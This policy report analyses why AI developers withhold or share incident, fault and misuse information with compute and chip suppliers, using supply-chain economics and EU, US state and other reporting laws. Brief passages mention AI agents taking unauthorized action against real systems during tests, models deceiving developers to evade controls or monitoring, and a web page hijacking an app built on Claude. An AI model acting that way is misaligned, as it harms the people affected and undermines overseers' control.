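*Information Sharing in a Supply Chain with Horizontal Competition* (Li, 2002) presents the standard model. One manufacturer supplies several competing retailers. Before each retailer gets its own imperfect estimate of demand, it decides whether to share that estimate with the manufacturer. Once the estimates arrive, the retailers that agreed to share them do so, the manufacturer sets a wholesale price, and the retailers choose how much to order. In an AI version, the developers would be the retailers and a compute provider would be the manufacturer.

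Sharing information with a manufacturer affects a retailer in two ways. The manufacturer uses the information to set its price, which is the direct effect. Other retailers change their orders when they learn or infer what the retailer shared, which is the leakage effect.

The direct effect arises even with a single buyer. Suppose a developer rents capacity from one compute provider and resells it as an AI service. If it sells q units, customers pay a − q for each, where a measures the strength of demand. Demand is equally likely to be weak (a = 8) or strong (a = 12), and only the developer learns which before it orders. The provider has no production costs.

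If the provider charges w per unit, the developer maximizes its profit by ordering (a − w)/2 units, and that profit is the square of the quantity ordered. A provider that hears nothing plans for average demand, a = 10, so it expects to sell (10 − w)/2 units and does best by charging 5. A provider that knows the value of a charges a/2, which is 4 when demand is weak and 6 when demand is strong.

| | Provider's price | Units ordered | Developer's profit | Provider's revenue |
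|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer silent, weak demand | 5 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 7.5 |
| Developer silent, strong demand | 5 | 3.5 | 12.25 | 17.5 |
| **Developer silent, average** | 5 | 2.5 | **7.25** | **12.5** |
| Developer shares, weak demand | 4 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Developer shares, strong demand | 6 | 3 | 9 | 18 |
| **Developer shares, average** | 5 | 2.5 | **6.5** | **13** |

Sharing costs the developer 0.75 on average, because the provider raises its price when the developer wants to buy a lot. The provider gains only 0.5, so it would lose money if it fully compensated the developer.

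When demand is weak, the developer would want to tell the provider, because doing so raises its earnings from 2.25 to 4. But if it reported only weak demand, the provider would take silence as a sign of strong demand and charge 6. This is why it matters that Li's retailers commit to a policy before they know what they will have to report.

Holding the provider's price at 5 isolates the effect of leakage. A second developer now sells an identical service but doesn't know whether demand is weak or strong. While only the first developer knows, it earns 3.78 on average. If its knowledge leaks, the rival orders more in a strong market and less in a weak one, and the first developer's average profit falls to 3.22.

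In *Information Leakage in Supply Chains*, Kong, Rajagopalan and Zhang retell the real case of Newbury Comics, a small American chain of record shops that was good at spotting the next hit. Newbury gave its sales figures to SoundScan, a tracking service, which passed them on to record labels and to Handleman, a company that managed the record shelves at Wal-Mart. Handleman used the figures to decide what Wal-Mart should stock. When Newbury realized that it was losing its advantage this way, it stopped sharing its figures.

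Leakage can also help the firm that shares. Li finds that it encourages retailers to share information about their costs, probably because a rival that learns a competitor has low costs will order less. But the direct effect still discourages retailers from sharing this information.

### When a supplier can buy the information

Every retailer in Li's model loses by sharing, so none shares unless the manufacturer pays. The manufacturer can afford to pay when s ≤ (n − 2)(n + 1)/2, where n is the number of retailers and s measures the error in their demand estimates relative to how much demand varies.

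With one buyer, the right-hand side is −1, and s can't be negative, so the supplier can never pay enough. With two buyers, s must be 0, which means the estimates have to be perfect. With three, s can be as high as 2, and with ten it can be as high as 44. Nvidia has many customers, so it would find it much easier to buy information on these terms than a compute provider with two or three developers would.

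Zhang (2002), in *Vertical information exchange in a supply chain with duopoly retailers*, studies two retailers whose products differ. He also finds that neither will share voluntarily, but that a payment can leave all three firms better off when the retailers' estimates are less accurate or when leakage helps them more. Li's condition on accuracy is the opposite. In both models the manufacturer passes on what it hears, so a retailer that shares also learns from the others' estimates. This is probably worth more to a firm whose own estimate is poor, but in Li's model, where the products are identical, the harm from tougher competition apparently outweighs it. The theory therefore gives no general answer on whether vague or precise information is easier to buy.

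A supplier may have good reason to pass on what it hears. Kong and colleagues describe a model by Anand and Goyal in which an established retailer orders first and a newcomer orders second. The supplier always tells the newcomer the size of the first order, because the newcomer will buy more if that order shows strong demand. If the supplier stayed silent whenever demand was weak, the newcomer would soon work out what the silence meant. The established retailer sometimes protects itself by ordering the same amount whatever the demand.

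A binding confidentiality agreement prevents this kind of leak, although rivals may still infer something from the supplier's prices. *Confidentiality and Information Sharing in Supply Chain Coordination* (Li and Zhang, 2008) models retailers that compete on price. No retailer shares information without confidentiality. If competition is intense, confidential sharing can benefit everyone, though the manufacturer may have to pay for the information. Sharing can help because retailers infer strong demand from a high wholesale price and raise their own prices, which reduces the manufacturer's sales. To avoid this, the manufacturer keeps its price lower than it otherwise would, which weakens the direct effect of sharing.

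If the retailers compete on quantity instead, confidentiality doesn't make sharing worthwhile. A high wholesale price still signals strong demand, but here retailers respond by ordering more, which gives the manufacturer a reason to raise the price further.

It isn't obvious which case AI resembles. Developers publish prices, as in the first case. But when chips are scarce, how much each developer can sell depends on how much capacity it has ordered, as in the second.

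Developers seem to worry about what a compute provider could infer. OpenAI's contract with CoreWeave lets CoreWeave measure how its machines are running only to track its own performance. But this doesn't show that the worry has stopped anyone from reporting a safety problem.

Confidentiality can also keep information from the people who need it. Ron Ireland, who helped develop Wal-Mart's system for planning with its suppliers, said that Wal-Mart was willing to share its forecasts, but that the suppliers' sales teams were scared to show them to their own head offices, in case the forecasts leaked and Wal-Mart blamed the sales teams. The same fear could stop Amazon's AI researchers from passing a Frontier Model Forum warning on to AWS.

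### How safety information differs from a sales forecast

In these models, the supplier can use what it learns only to set a price or to tip off other buyers. But a chip maker that hears about a faulty chip can also replace it.

Suppose, in the worked example, that telling the provider also leads to a repair worth v to the developer. If v is more than 0.75, the developer will share for free. If v is between 0.25 and 0.75, it needs some compensation, which the provider can now afford. Silence remains the best outcome for the two together only if v is below 0.25. For a chip that ruins training runs, v would be very large. Anthropic's report to Google's engineers fits the model for the same reason, though Anthropic had already worked around the bug and so stood to gain less from a repair.

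Most safety information reveals little about demand, so the direct effect is also likely to be small. A compute provider would learn almost nothing about how much computing Anthropic will need next year from the internet addresses of forty fraudulent accounts. It would learn more from a report that a large share of Anthropic's traffic came from distillers whom Anthropic was about to ban. But the provider also receives the developer's orders for capacity, which are probably a better guide to demand than any misuse report.

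Even a revealing report can't raise the developer's costs while a contract fixes the price, as Anthropic's deal with SpaceX does. The report can directly raise those costs when the contract comes up for renewal, and SpaceX can make that happen sooner by giving notice.

The models omit other risks of sharing safety information. A supplier that also sells a competing model could use details of a weakness in Claude's safeguards to win over Anthropic's customers. A list of misused accounts may include legitimate customers whose logins were stolen, and a model host could approach them with its own offer. A payment might not solve this problem, because the developer would lose any business the supplier won. The supplier may also leak the information unintentionally. Kong and colleagues mention hackers who broke into the computers of Foxconn, which makes electronics for Apple and HP, and published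 information about its clients' purchases.

It also matters whether the supplier can check what a developer tells it. Kong and colleagues summarize work by Shamir showing that retailers have no incentive to report demand truthfully when nobody can verify their reports. A developer might similarly blame a provider's hardware for its own mistake, or exaggerate a fault to get a discount. A small program that reproduces the fault largely solves this problem, because the supplier can run it.

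Another difference is that large developers buy from several suppliers at once. *Information Sharing in a Supply Chain with a Common Retailer* studies two competing manufacturers that sell through one retailer. The retailer will share its information for free if the manufacturers' unit costs fall enough as they produce more, but not if those costs rise. A manufacturer whose costs fall with volume might respond to news of strong demand by cutting its price instead of raising it. A data center with idle machines may be in that position, while a provider that has run out of chips faces costs that rise with volume.

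No published study appears to measure either of Li's effects between an AI developer and its suppliers. For hardware faults and compiler bugs, the value of a fix to the developer probably outweighs both effects. This is less clear for misuse data, because the fix often helps the supplier or its other customers more than the developer.

### Choosing not to find out

A duty to share information applies only to what a firm knows, so it might make the firm less willing to investigate. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, model when this happens. A firm can pay to learn how harmful its product is, and depending on the rule, it either must publish the result or may keep it private. Customers, who bear the harm themselves, pay less for a product they think is dangerous.

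In an invented example, a product costs nothing to make, and customers would pay 10 − q per unit for q units if it were harmless. The harm from each unit is equally likely to be 0 or 4, and customers subtract the harm they expect from what they will pay. The firm earns 25 if customers know the product is harmless, 9 if they know the harm is 4, and 16 if nobody knows and customers assume a harm of 2.

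A firm that must publish its test results earns an average of 17 if it tests, only 1 more than if it doesn't. If the firm can hide a bad result, the test is worth at least 4.5, because a good result still earns it 25 and a bad one leaves it no worse off than if it had never tested. A firm that would have to pay 3 for the test will therefore run it only if disclosure is voluntary.

Customers in the model know that firms hide bad news, so silence makes them suspicious. But they can't assume the worst, because some silent firms haven't tested. Firms with bad results benefit because customers can't tell them apart from firms that haven't tested. A compute provider that hears nothing from a developer has the same difficulty. The silence could mean that nothing happened, that the developer never looked, or that it looked and chose not to share what it found.

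Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society, and they could not find a simple condition for when each is better. Mandatory disclosure gives customers everything that firms know, but firms may test less and so know less. If the government could order firms to do the right amount of testing, mandatory disclosure would clearly be better.

The result depends on who pays for the harm. Under a negligence rule, a firm pays only if it was careless. In the model, firms take enough care to avoid liability, so customers still bear the harm and the result stays the same. Under strict liability, the firm pays whether or not it was careless. Customers know they will be fully compensated, so bad news about the product doesn't put them off. Disclosure no longer reduces sales, and a duty to disclose no longer discourages testing. The firm still wants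 to know the risk so it can set a price that covers what it will owe.

A firm under strict liability may even want to publish bad news about its product. If a drug is safer when taken with meals, telling patients this reduces what the maker pays out in compensation. Polinsky and Shavell add that patients need some reason to follow the advice, such as losing their compensation if they ignore it.

OpenAI's promise to cover CoreWeave against lawsuits over unlawful use works a little like strict liability. It gives CoreWeave less reason to worry about misuse and OpenAI a reason to share anything that would reduce what it has to pay, such as which machines to isolate. But the promise presumably wouldn't cover harm to CoreWeave's reputation, so OpenAI could still lose something by telling CoreWeave about misuse.

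A duty to tell suppliers could plausibly make developers investigate less, but there is no good evidence of this in AI. Developers have reason to look for misuse anyway, since fraud and distillation cost them money. The risk is greater for expensive investigations that a developer can skip. ByteDance, for instance, sometimes traces a fault to a particular unit on a chip. If it had to share every such finding with a manufacturer that also supplies its competitors, it might just replace the chip without tracing the fault.

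### Leaving it to others

A warning about an attack helps every firm that receives it, even those that never send one, so firms are tempted to free ride. Avin, Belfield and colleagues described this problem in *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (2021). A developer risks its reputation by reporting an incident, and it has little reason to do so if it can't trust its competitors to report theirs.

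Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a study of insurance for AI agents, doubt that any voluntary system will persuade developers to share near misses that could hurt their reputations. They regard anonymous, pooled incident data as a public good and want governments to require some disclosure. Trout works for a company that specializes in AI insurance, and such companies need this data to set prices. The contributors include employees of Anthropic and OpenAI, but the contributors may not all endorse every claim.

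Sharing safety information with a supplier can benefit the developer's competitors. A developer might spend a week isolating a fault in a chip, and the manufacturer would then correct the design for every buyer, including developers that did nothing. The engineers' statement that customers usually just exchange faulty chips fits this explanation, but those customers may have been too busy to investigate.

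Free riding evidently doesn't stop all sharing in AI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google exchange information on distillation in what Bloomberg calls a "rare collaboration". The same distillers were harming all three, and the Frontier Model Forum is small enough that members can probably tell who isn't contributing.

A supplier can also reward customers for reporting. Software companies already pay outsiders who find security flaws, and Avin and colleagues proposed similar bounties for safety problems in AI systems. In one model that Kong and colleagues review, the manufacturer charges each retailer a different price and gives a discount to those that report strong demand, which gives retailers a financial reason to tell the truth. A compute provider could similarly credit a developer's account for a useful fault report. Customers that install Nvidia's automatic monitoring don't even have to write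 a report.

### Lawyers and investigations

After a serious incident, a company's lawyers may take control of the investigation because anything the engineers write down could become evidence in a lawsuit. Trout and colleagues report that this has happened in cyber insurance, where insurers and their clients sometimes preferred to hire lawyers rather than safety engineers, and buried technical findings that might have shown negligence. Trout and colleagues also cite evidence that insurers have helped clients hide damaging information. They see "no reason to think AI will be immune", which is a reasonable prediction, but not evidence that this has happened in AI.

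Sharing such findings with a supplier is awkward because the supplier may become the firm's opponent in a lawsuit. If an intruder reaches OpenAI's machines through CoreWeave's network, each company might blame the other. Under their contract, who pays for OpenAI's help with the investigation also depends on the cause, so both companies have a financial interest in the investigators' findings.

Negligence law may discourage candor more than Polinsky and Shavell's model implies. In the model, courts judge a firm's care perfectly, so a careful firm has nothing to fear from its own records. Real courts read an engineer's worried email after the accident, when the danger looks obvious, and may conclude that a careful firm was negligent.

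Firms also take a legal risk by staying silent. Polinsky and Shavell point to lawsuits over undisclosed risks from drugs, medical devices, cars and tobacco. A compute provider would be furious to learn after a break-in that its customer had known about the intruder for a month. A deadline like the 72 hours in OpenAI's contract also limits how long lawyers can delay a notice, although they can still make it uninformative.

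Lawyers don't always prevent disclosure. Anthropic described its own mistakes in some detail in its public account of its three faults. But those faults mostly led to bad answers, and a company would probably be more guarded about a fault that had injured someone.

### Promises to customers

Privacy is the deterrent to sharing with the clearest evidence in AI. AWS does not share flagged Bedrock prompts with the models' developers, and customers objected when Anthropic was going to receive them. Anthropic's privacy rules slowed its engineers' search for the cause of Claude's bad answers. In both cases, privacy promises kept data from a developer or its staff, but similar promises would discourage a developer from sending customers' conversations to a chip maker.

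These promises cover only some of the information a supplier might want. A bug report can omit all information about users, and a cloud company can benefit from knowing that a card number was stolen without seeing the related conversations.

Totals reveal less than individual records. In Li's model, the manufacturer needs only the sum of the retailers' estimates, and Kong and colleagues note that secure protocols let firms compute such a sum while keeping each contribution private. A chip maker could use the same approach to learn how often a part fails across its customers without learning how often it failed at OpenAI. Trout and colleagues likewise consider anonymizing incident data a solvable engineering problem. Totals wouldn't help a cloud company find the invoice fraudsters, though, because it needs their addresses or payment patterns.

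A developer that wants to hide an embarrassing failure from a supplier can also use customer privacy as an excuse, and outsiders can't easily check the claim. The excuse is least convincing when the failure involves only the developer's own machines.

### Antitrust

Competition law forbids rivals from fixing prices or dividing up customers, and lawyers worry that exchanging sensitive information could look like a step toward either. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) argues that the possibility of an antitrust case may deter developers from working together on safety, even if they would win. Anthropic asked US regulators in 2024 to explain what kinds of safety cooperation the law allows.

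Some evidence suggests that this fear affects behavior. Employees of leading developers often say off the record that their companies' lawyers are a central reason they don't collaborate more, according to Just Security. This evidence is secondhand, and employees may find it easier to blame antitrust law than to admit that their company doesn't want to help a competitor.

The law has also become less clear. In late 2024, the two US antitrust agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, issued in 2000, without replacing them. In February 2026, they asked for comments on new guidance (Amato, 2026, *FTC and DOJ Request Public Comments*). Companies have had some reassurance about sharing information on security threats since 2014, when the agencies said that "properly designed" sharing of cyber threat information should not raise antitrust concerns (quoted in Next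 TV, *DOJ: Cyberthreat Info Sharing Not Antitrust Violation*). But that reassurance may not cover everything a developer knows about a misbehaving model.

Competitors can share information legally, as the Frontier Model Forum does under arrangements designed to comply with antitrust rules and protect members' intellectual property. But firms might not share much more even if the legal risk were removed. US insurers have a special exemption that lets them pool claims data, yet Trout and colleagues report that insurers have often withheld their data in the hope of setting better prices than their competitors.

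Antitrust is a weaker reason for keeping information from a supplier than from a rival. The antitrust risk increases if the supplier sells a competing model, as Google does, or passes sensitive information from one developer to another. But a report about a faulty chip doesn't need to include prices, customers or release plans, so withholding it from Nvidia would be hard to justify on antitrust grounds.

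## What AI laws require and who receives the reports

A law could override most of these reasons for silence, but so far AI laws mainly require reports to governments. The Frontier Model Forum describes incident reporting as typically going one way, from industry to an authority, and the main AI statutes in Europe and the United States follow this pattern. None of them appears to require a frontier developer to tell a compute or tooling provider about an incident. The closest requirement is in an EU cybersecurity law, which from December 2027 will require companies to report security flaws to the makers of the flawed parts.

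| Law and starting date | Who must report | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (in practice December 2027 or August 2028) | The company that sells the system under its own name | A death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | A national authority or the EU's AI Office |
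| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models (August 2025) | The model's developer | A serious incident | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| California's SB 53 (January 2026) | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days; 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, an appropriate authority |
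| New York's RAISE Act (January 2027) | Large frontier developers, with revenue above $500 million | The same as in California | 72 hours | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services |

### Serious incidents under the EU AI Act

The AI Act treats a system as high-risk if it performs certain sensitive tasks, such as screening job applicants, or serves as a safety component in some regulated products. The company that sells the system under its own name must report serious incidents. This report calls that company the "maker" instead of the Act's term, "provider", to avoid confusion with compute providers.

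Under the rule, which the Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* reproduces, the time limit runs from the day the maker, or the organization using the system, learns of the incident. The maker may send an incomplete report first and finish it later. It must also investigate, and it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A maker that wanted its cloud company to replace a suspect chip might therefore have to tell the authorities first.

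Judging by the dates, nobody has to file these reports yet. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that came into force in July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring, and set August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 73 formally took effect in August 2026, but the rules that determine which systems are high-risk did not. A weaker duty applies in the meantime. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) points out that general product safety rules require the maker of any AI system to inform authorities if it has reason to believe the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights.

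The amendments also changed who receives some reports. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the report usually goes to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, if the same company developed both the system and the model inside it. The AI Office then passes the relevant information to a national authority. In other cases, the national authority receives the report and notifies the Commission. Neither route includes the maker's suppliers.

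Developers of the most capable general-purpose models already have a separate duty to report serious incidents under Article 55. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission's template for these reports, described in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, states that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing. That may reassure some lawyers who would otherwise advise a company to write down as little as possible.

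The EU's code of practice sets a reporting deadline in days, which Article 55 does not. The code is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the Act. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Amazon and Microsoft signed it in 2025, while Meta refused. Signatories promise to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights, to the AI Office within five days. If OpenAI's weights were stolen from CoreWeave's machines, this commitment would cover the theft, but OpenAI's contract might not require it to tell CoreWeave.

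The code also asks developers to make it easier for customers, users and other third parties to send them information about serious incidents. A compute provider that noticed something alarming could use this channel to tell the developer, but the code does not ask the developer to share incident information with the provider.

### Information between firms

Article 25, the AI Act's main rule on information sharing between firms, mostly requires suppliers to give information to their customers. Anyone who supplies a model, tool, service or component for a high-risk system must make a written agreement with the system's maker, according to the current text in the European Commission's *Article 25*. The agreement specifies the information, technical access and other help the maker needs from the supplier to comply with the Act. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt, unless the tool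 is a general-purpose model.

Suppose a French company sells a tool that uses Claude, through Amazon Bedrock, to rank job applicants. AWS, and perhaps Anthropic, would owe the company information about the model and the hosting. If the tool turned out to reject applicants because of their ethnic origin, the company would have to report this to an authority. Article 25 would not require the company to tell AWS or Anthropic, or Anthropic to tell Nvidia.

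Cloud providers might learn of incidents indirectly, through makers' requests for information. Schnurr distinguishes "push", in which a supplier volunteers information, from "pull", in which the maker asks for it, and he expects makers to ask when they investigate an incident. A maker that uses a model through a cloud service will often need to ask, because it may have little or no access to the service's logs. If it requests the logs from a particular afternoon, AWS could infer that something probably went wrong then, but would learn no more than the request implies.

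Article 25 also leaves unclear how far up the supply chain it applies. The text refers to an agreement between the maker and each supplier, but the French company may have no contract with Anthropic and may not know who AWS's other suppliers are. Schnurr recommends that each firm deal only with its direct supplier, which would then obtain what it needs from its own suppliers. He would also let suppliers rule out high-risk uses of their products, provided they don't knowingly accept such uses. This would keep the rule from applying to every digital service that an AI system uses. It would also suit large suppliers, and Microsoft is among the companies that gave support or input to the series in which the paper appeared.

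Schnurr says Article 73 does not require firms in the supply chain to cooperate when someone investigates an incident. Any such duty must come from Article 25. The July amendments added fines for breaking Article 25 but did not change who must give information to whom. The AI Office may write voluntary model terms for contracts between makers and suppliers, and these could include a clause requiring makers to tell suppliers about incidents that involve their parts.

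The European Commission's *Article 26* does require some incident reports to go to a supplier. An organization that uses a high-risk system and identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the system's maker, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. The Commission's draft guidance interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025). A shop that used the French hiring tool would have about a day to warn the French company. The obligation to warn suppliers stops at that company. That makes sense if the fault is in the tool itself, but if the fault is in Claude or a chip, the company can't retrain the model or repair the hardware.

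Articles 25 and 26 belong to the postponed high-risk rules, so they too will apply from December 2027 at the earliest.

### California, New York and Illinois

SB 53 requires reports of fewer kinds of event than its name for them, "critical safety incident", might suggest. Sidhu and colleagues list four:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a frontier model's weights, and this results in death or bodily injury
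- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, which causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior

A catastrophic risk is, roughly, one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. A fake-invoice scheme run by six people falls far below that threshold. The theft of a model's weights is reportable only if someone is hurt, so a developer that discovered the theft before anyone was hurt might not have to report it to California.

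Some recent failures would probably also fall outside the law. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute and two developers disclosed that AI agents had taken unauthorized action against real systems and people during tests. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the institute alone counted nineteen such events in ten test runs. Under SB 53, a developer must report an agent that breaks into someone's computer only if the agent causes an injury, deceives the developer in the way described above or sets off a catastrophe. Schwab and colleagues also cite a comparison of SB 53 with the EU's rules, which found no duty to report near misses and no way to combine related incidents that are each too small to count on their own.

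A compute provider would have trouble learning even about incidents that qualify for reporting. California exempts the reports from its public records law and will anonymize its annual summary of them. The Office of Emergency Services must also accept reports from the public, so a compute provider could submit one, but only about an incident it already knew about.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027 and adopts California's definition. An earlier version tied reporting to much greater harm, at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. The main difference for developers is the deadline, which is 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California. A developer that suspected its compute provider's hardware might have to file in New York before the provider had finished its tests, and the Frontier Model Forum warns against that kind of haste.

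Illinois's SB 315, which became law in July 2026, is similar and also takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028 it will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, and the law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to do so. An auditor could usefully ask whether a developer has a procedure for warning its compute provider about a break-in, but the law does not appear to require such a procedure.

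### The EU's duty to tell a component's maker

The Cyber Resilience Act is an EU law on the security of connected products. Unlike these AI laws, it requires a manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component of its product to report it to whoever makes or maintains the component, including the maintainers of open-source code (Article 13(6)). The manufacturer must also deal with the vulnerability in its own product, and if it has written a fix, it must share the relevant code or documentation with the component's maker.

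OpenAI did much the same voluntarily in 2023, when it sent a patch to the maintainers of redis-py. The new law would make this compulsory for any product it covers. It would also give the maintainers of a program like LiteLLM a right to hear about security flaws that a commercial user had found in the program.

The duty applies from December 11, 2027. Since September 11, 2026, another part of the law has required manufacturers to warn a national cybersecurity team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in their product. During the fifteen months between those dates, EU law does not require a company to also tell the maker of the flawed component.

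The law covers hardware and software that companies sell in the EU and that can connect to a device or network. A robot with a built-in AI model would count, and so would an installed AI application such as ChatGPT's desktop app. Remote software counts as part of the product if the manufacturer designed it and the product could not perform one of its functions without it. The law could therefore cover much of ChatGPT's server software through the app. A service that people reach only through a web browser, as ChatGPT was in March 2023, generally would not be covered.

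The Cyber Resilience Act overlaps with the AI Act in places. Under the July 2026 amendments, a high-risk AI system that is covered by the Cyber Resilience Act and meets certain of its conditions also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, according to the Future of Life Institute's text.

It is less clear whether the duty applies to rented servers and their chips. They run the software behind an app, but the app's manufacturer didn't design them, and lawyers could disagree about whether they are components of its product. The law presumably doesn't cover a cluster that a developer uses only for training, because the developer doesn't sell it.

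Even for a covered product, the duty applies only to vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses that an attacker could exploit. The compiler bug that made Claude drop its most likely token would not normally qualify, and neither would a chip that occasionally multiplies wrongly. Misuse data, such as a list of stolen cards, falls outside the duty because it doesn't describe a flaw in a component. A prompt that gets past a model's safeguards is a harder case. If a company builds Claude into an app and discovers that a malicious web page can take control of it, the company might have to tell Anthropic. That would help Anthropic learn about failures, but it would not inform Anthropic's own suppliers.

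### Federal plans in the United States

In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed a rule that would have required American cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers and to tell the government when one of them trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. These duties resemble the record keeping and verification that Heim and colleagues recommend.

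There is no sign that the department issued a final rule. The training reports depended on the executive order that Heim and colleagues used as their case study, which has since been revoked. The identity checks rested on an older order that President Trump signed in 2021, so they might be easier to revive. Even if adopted in full, the proposal would have sent information from compute providers to the government, and only about foreign customers. It would have given cloud companies a reason to ask these customers what they were training, but no right to know how people misused the finished models.

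Some suppliers have made commitments under the White House accord of September 2026. Reuters reported on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. Several of the six companies supply others in the group, so the standards could cover warnings between customers and suppliers. But the commitments are voluntary, and the steps announced so far concern each company's own controls.

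### What companies tell investors

Suppliers could also learn of AI failures through disclosures required by US securities law. Companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, and anyone can read their filings. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, November 2026) tested how well these filings reflect the harm that AI has caused.

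The researchers collected 9,001 incidents from three public databases and 18,229 filings by 328 companies that had provided or used the AI systems involved. They had a language model sort the incidents and the risks named in the filings into the same 24 types, such as discrimination or security vulnerabilities. On a sample of 100 incidents, its labels agreed closely with a human's. For 1,901 incidents, at least one company involved had filed reports both before and after the incident, so the researchers could check whether those filings named the same type of risk.

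This test is generous, because a general warning that AI may give false answers counts as covering a specific false answer. Even so, half of the 1,901 incidents belonged to a type of risk that the company never disclosed. Filings covered 67% of system failures, such as errors, unreliability and security weaknesses, but only 2% of what the study calls social system harms, such as disinformation and the concentration of power.

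Two incidents at Alphabet, Google's parent company, illustrate the difference. In November 2024, its Gemini chatbot told a student to die, a type of risk Alphabet had already listed in its filings. That same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%, and Alphabet listed no matching risk in its filings before or afterward.

Allmendinger and colleagues conclude that companies mostly disclose harms that could cost them money. For example, companies failed to disclose the risk type for 42% of fraud and scam incidents. In most of those, an outsider or a user had misused the system, so the victims bore the loss. For the same reason, developers may have little incentive to warn compute providers about misuse.

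Companies reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents, or 1.7%. When a filing had already named the risk, the company usually left the passage unchanged afterward or revised it only in general terms. Most of this nondisclosure was probably legal, because one misleading chatbot answer hardly affects the finances of a company as large as Alphabet. The share of incidents whose risk type went undisclosed fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026.

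The study includes only companies registered with the commission that had already filed annual reports, so it leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic. This is a large gap, since the databases link OpenAI to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet. The databases also rely on news coverage, so a faulty chip that a developer quietly replaced would never appear in them.

More importantly for suppliers, the study measures what companies disclose to investors and provides no direct evidence about private notices, so the 1.7% figure does not estimate how often a chip maker or cloud company hears about a failure. A company could have phoned its compute provider about any of the other 1,868 incidents without mentioning the call in a filing. A compiler bug would rarely be important enough to tell investors about, even if the company promptly reported it to the maintainers.

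## Laws in other industries that send failure reports to suppliers and makers

From December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to report security flaws in a component to its maker. Laws on chemicals, medical devices and aircraft already require a product's users to give similar warnings to the firm that made or supplied it. US car law took a different course after Firestone tires failed on Ford vehicles in the 1990s. Firestone had the best evidence and Ford lacked it, but Congress chose to send the data to a regulator.

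### Chemicals: telling the supplier about a new hazard

REACH, the EU's main law on chemicals, dates from 2006. Before then, companies could sell most older chemicals with little testing, and public authorities had to show that a substance was dangerous before restricting it. REACH moved much of that work to the companies that make and import chemicals. But a chemical maker may know little about how people in its customers' factories breathe in the product or mix it with something else.

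Article 34 requires a firm to tell its supplier about any new information on a chemical's hazardous properties, whatever the firm uses the chemical for (*Duty to communicate information on substances and mixtures up the supply chain*, 2020). The firm must also report anything that casts doubt on the precautions in the safety data sheet, the supplier's document on a product's hazards and handling. This second duty applies only to uses that the supply chain has formally identified. A distributor that receives either kind of information must pass it on to its own supplier.

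*Duty to communicate information up and down the supply chain*, guidance from the French research agency CNRS, defines information as "new" if the supplier has not already provided it and it is not publicly available. MSDS-Europe's *The obligations of the downstream user in the REACH communication* gives examples such as a firm's own test results and sudden health effects among its workers.

Suppose a paint factory finds that a solvent soaks through the gloves its distributor recommends and burns workers' hands. The factory tells the distributor, which tells the manufacturer. Another article of *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2007) then requires the manufacturer to correct the safety data sheet without delay. The manufacturer must also send the new version, free of charge, to everyone it has supplied in the past 12 months, so one factory's report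 can protect workers at other factories.

National authorities in each EU country enforce REACH and set the penalties. There appears to be no published audit of how often firms comply with Article 34, or study of whether it has prevented injuries. ClientEarth, an environmental law group that wants stricter rules, says REACH's information requirements were "insufficient to ensure information flow in the supply chain". This is only weak evidence about Article 34, because it comes from a campaigner and is about the law as a whole. An inspector would find violations hard to spot, because a factory that never told its supplier about the gloves may not have written anything down.

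### Medical devices: hospitals that don't report

Hospitals are usually the first to learn that a pump or an implant has hurt someone. In 1986 the US General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, found that hospitals reported less than 1% of their device problems to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). It also found that they were less likely to report more serious problems.

The Safe Medical Devices Act of 1990 required hospitals to report device-related deaths to both the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer, as FDA's *Medical Device Reporting* describes. Nursing homes and outpatient clinics have the same duty, but doctors' offices do not, according to FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements*.

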